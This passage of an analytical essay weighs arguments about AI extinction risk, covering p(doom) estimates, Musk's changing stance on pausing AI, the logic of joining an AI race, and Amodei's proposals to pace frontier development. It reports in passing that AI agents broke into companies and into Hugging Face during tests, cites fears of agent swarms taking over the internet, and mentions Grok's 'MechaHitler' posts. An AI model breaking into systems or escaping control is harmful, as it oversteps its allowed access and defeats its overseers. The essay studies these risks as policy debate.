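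Huang is right that nobody measured this number. A weather forecaster who says "10 per cent chance of rain" has made thousands of such forecasts, and anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. An engineer can use crash tests to estimate the chance that a car will roll over. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, and if the worst happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast. The tournament showed that a good record on other subjects is little help either. Hinton himself made a well-known wrong forecast in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

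A probability given without a model is also hard to argue with or update. Someone who disagrees with Carlsmith can say which premise he got wrong, but "10 to 20 per cent" comes with no premises to dispute. It is also unclear what should change it. Between 2024 and 2026, AI agents broke into companies and laboratories began to speed up their own research, yet the popular range did not change. Other, reassuring news may have offset these developments, or the range may never have been closely tied to evidence.

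But that is no reason to ignore such numbers. Anyone who builds or sells the technology also acts on a belief that the risk is small enough to accept, and Huang has published no model for that belief either. A stated probability at least makes it easier to compare people's views with their actions. Hinton's 10 per cent suggests that he would give up a lot to avoid the danger and would not be astonished if everything went well. We can't tell from it whether 3 per cent would be a better estimate, but many decisions would be the same either way, just as few people would board an aircraft with even a 3 per cent chance of crashing.

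### Musk's changing conclusions

In July 2023 Musk said he would pause superintelligence if he could, and he founded xAI because he thought he couldn't. Two years later, at the launch of xAI's Grok 4, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

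He returned to the warning in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. According to NDTV Profit, he told the court that AI "could kill us all" and that he had helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He expected AI to be smarter than any human as soon as the following year.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told the lawyers that this was not a trial about the safety of AI. When Musk kept bringing up the end of humanity, she told him that the jury had understood: "They got it. It's enough" (SFist). While the jury was out of the room, she remarked that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the dangers he described (AP, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). In May the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and she dismissed the case (Tabios,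 *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against his fears.

By July he no longer wanted a pause even in principle. He told The Economist that he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and summed up his philosophy as "Let's enjoy the ride". He also said people probably shouldn't press a stop button if there were one, because the most likely outcome was incredible abundance for everyone.

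In 2023 he thought a pause was desirable but impossible. He still thinks it is impossible, but now he also thinks it is probably undesirable. His reason is that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, which he also said several times in 2023. This is a poor reason, because a risk can be too high to take even when a good outcome is more likely, as in Russian roulette.

The case against the button is stronger if it rests on the deaths that a delay would allow. About 60 million people die every year, out of a little over eight billion. On the very generous assumption that a superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would allow the deaths of about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. But if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, say from 15 per cent to 14, it would save more lives on average than it lost,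 even without counting anyone not yet born.

The same arithmetic counts against a very long stop. After twenty years, the delay would have led to as many deaths as completely removing a 15 per cent risk would prevent. People who care about future generations will accept a longer delay, and people who doubt that a delay would make AI any safer will accept none. Knowing the most likely outcome is not enough to decide whether to stop or for how long.

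Musk still wanted some precautions. In the same interview he suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety, and that each give its rivals a week or two to examine a new model before release. Governments would act only if a company ignored a problem that others had raised. His reason was that officials without deep technical knowledge can't easily judge whether a model is fit for release (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He also wanted Chinese laboratories to take part, with warnings going to both Washington and Beijing, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

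Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them. But they also have a motive to exaggerate faults, or to go easy on each other to avoid delaying releases. In 2023 Musk had asked for a neutral referee, which competitors are not. A review just before release can also come too late. Later in the week that Musk recorded the interview, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during internal tests, before such a review would have taken place. xAI had also stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, through which several of its rivals already shared information about threats.

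### Does being unable to stop AI justify building it?

In August Musk explained his reasoning more bluntly to staff at Cursor, a programming-tools company that SpaceX had bought (SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI). He said AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that his company therefore had to build it before anyone else did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody will be able to control it, it shouldn't matter who builds it first.

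There is an answer to this. Parents can't control their adult children, but they do influence what those children want. In October Musk argued along these lines to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. He said that no individual could stop AI, so he could either watch or take part, and that taking part might give him some means of steering it (Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026)). Put in order, the argument is:

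1. AI beyond human control is coming, and no single person or company can prevent it.
2. Whoever builds it can influence what it will be like.
3. A more careful builder would give it better aims than the others would.
4. So a careful person should join the race and try to win.

Anthropic reasons similarly. Lawfare quotes the company's statement that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the front. Coxon thinks the whole company is stuck in this logic. He says "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*).

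The first premise is true if it means that no company can stop AI alone, but doubtful if it means that no group could. Suppose there are two companies, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if both race, 12 per cent if one slows down, and 5 per cent if both do. A company that slowed down alone would give up its lead and lower the risk by only 3 percentage points, without ending the race. If both slowed down, the risk would fall by two-thirds. Being unable to stop the race alone is therefore a reason to seek an agreement, not to go faster.

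Joining the AI race can also speed it up. Musk told The Economist that he had created OpenAI to counter Google, that Anthropic had then come out of OpenAI, and that all this had accelerated AI, which he had not intended. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration". But his account is also evidence that a single founder can affect the pace, which counts against his claim that his own choices can't.

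So the argument depends on the third premise and on how much more careful the new company is. Suppose a newcomer has a one-in-five chance of winning, and its entry raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point because everyone hurries. To make up for this, a superintelligence built by the newcomer would have to be at least five percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe than one built by whoever would otherwise have won. A company only slightly more careful than its rivals would therefore raise the overall risk by joining.

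Musk's evidence is thin. His main proposal is still to make AI curious and truthful. He told Isaacson that forcing a model to accept contradictory claims could drive it mad, like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew after receiving conflicting orders. The film isn't evidence, but the idea that dishonesty could spread from one area of training to others is somewhat plausible, given what Betley and colleagues found when they trained models on secretly harmful code. In Huxiu's edited translation, however, he expects a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance. He seems to find this reassuring, yet a permanent reserve would be an existential catastrophe. The day before the interview was published, he also wrote that "super persuasive super intelligences" would overwhelm many people, and that he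 might be one of them (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026)). If so, taking part in AI development would give him less power to steer it than he suggests.

xAI's record also doesn't suggest an unusually careful company. In July 2025, the day before Musk presented Grok 4, Grok posted attacks on Jews on his social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company had to delete its posts. This was far from a catastrophe, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also had serious failures, but the argument holds only if xAI is clearly better than they are.

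Musk's financial interests are another reason to be suspicious of his views. The Economist noted that looking on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies sell AI and robots. This may explain why he holds his views, but it doesn't affect whether premise 1 is true. His interests matter more where he gives no argument and asks people to trust his judgement, as he does when he says that abundance is the most likely outcome. Even there, his interests don't always favour optimism. His warnings might have slowed his rivals in 2023, while his optimism may help his share price now. The same caution applies to Huang, who sells AI chips, and to Anthropic's leaders, whose company was preparing to sell shares to the public when its staff gave their warnings.

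### What others conclude from the same danger

The warners' views on policy do not depend only on how large they think the risk is. Hubinger and Coxon both worked at Anthropic and take the risk of extinction seriously. Hubinger stayed to work on the problem, while Coxon left and called for companies to coordinate, possibly with a temporary limit on further increases in AI's abilities. Hinton wants global regulation. He argues that even countries which agree on nothing else want to stop AI from replacing humanity, and he doubts only whether they will act in time.

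For Yudkowsky and Soares it nearly does. They want an international treaty that halts progress towards superintelligence, and in their book they suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Yudkowsky did not sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* that March, he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This proposal is alarming but follows fairly directly from his premises. On the rough arithmetic above, removing a 95 per cent chance of extinction would be worth a delay of more than a century. People who put the chance at 10 per cent need to give much more weight to the danger of enforcing such a treaty, which might include war between nuclear powers.

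Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". His figure is higher than Musk's, but it is for a vaguer event. Amodei nevertheless rejects a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, so people should ask how to build it as well as whether to.

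This is a useful correction to the debate about p(doom). If careful work can cut the risk from 25 per cent to 2, neither number is a fixed property of AI. The same point counts against "enjoy the ride", which treats the odds as something people can't change. But it doesn't show that careful work can reduce the risk that much, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it can't with present methods.

Amodei wants to slow AI development and use the time to reduce the risk. In the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind about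 the pace because of AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, if more capable and no better behaved, could take over the entire internet.

His answer to the 2023 letter is reasonable about technical research, but it overlooks the other things people could have done with the time. Writing laws, training inspectors and negotiating with China all take years and don't require a dangerous model, and by his own account the world now has to do them quickly.

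In November he proposed a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier progress more generally. These measures are more specific than anything Musk has suggested, and permanent evaluators, unlike Musk's peer review, could notice trouble during training. Anthropic itself had gone a little further in June, calling for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*).

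Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included every relevant party. The question matters because such a pause would remove the first reason, and the other two would have to justify his position on their own. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would find out that it can't. Without a test stated in advance, people outside the company will find it hard to rely on the promise to stop.

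A slower pace also needs other people's consent. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support soon after the September essay. This counts against the claim that rivals would never agree to slow down, although expressing support doesn't commit them to anything. The governments were less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Even the mildest proposal therefore faces the objection that Hinton and others raised against the pause letter in 2023, although the heads of the leading American laboratories now say they would accept a limit if it applied to everyone.
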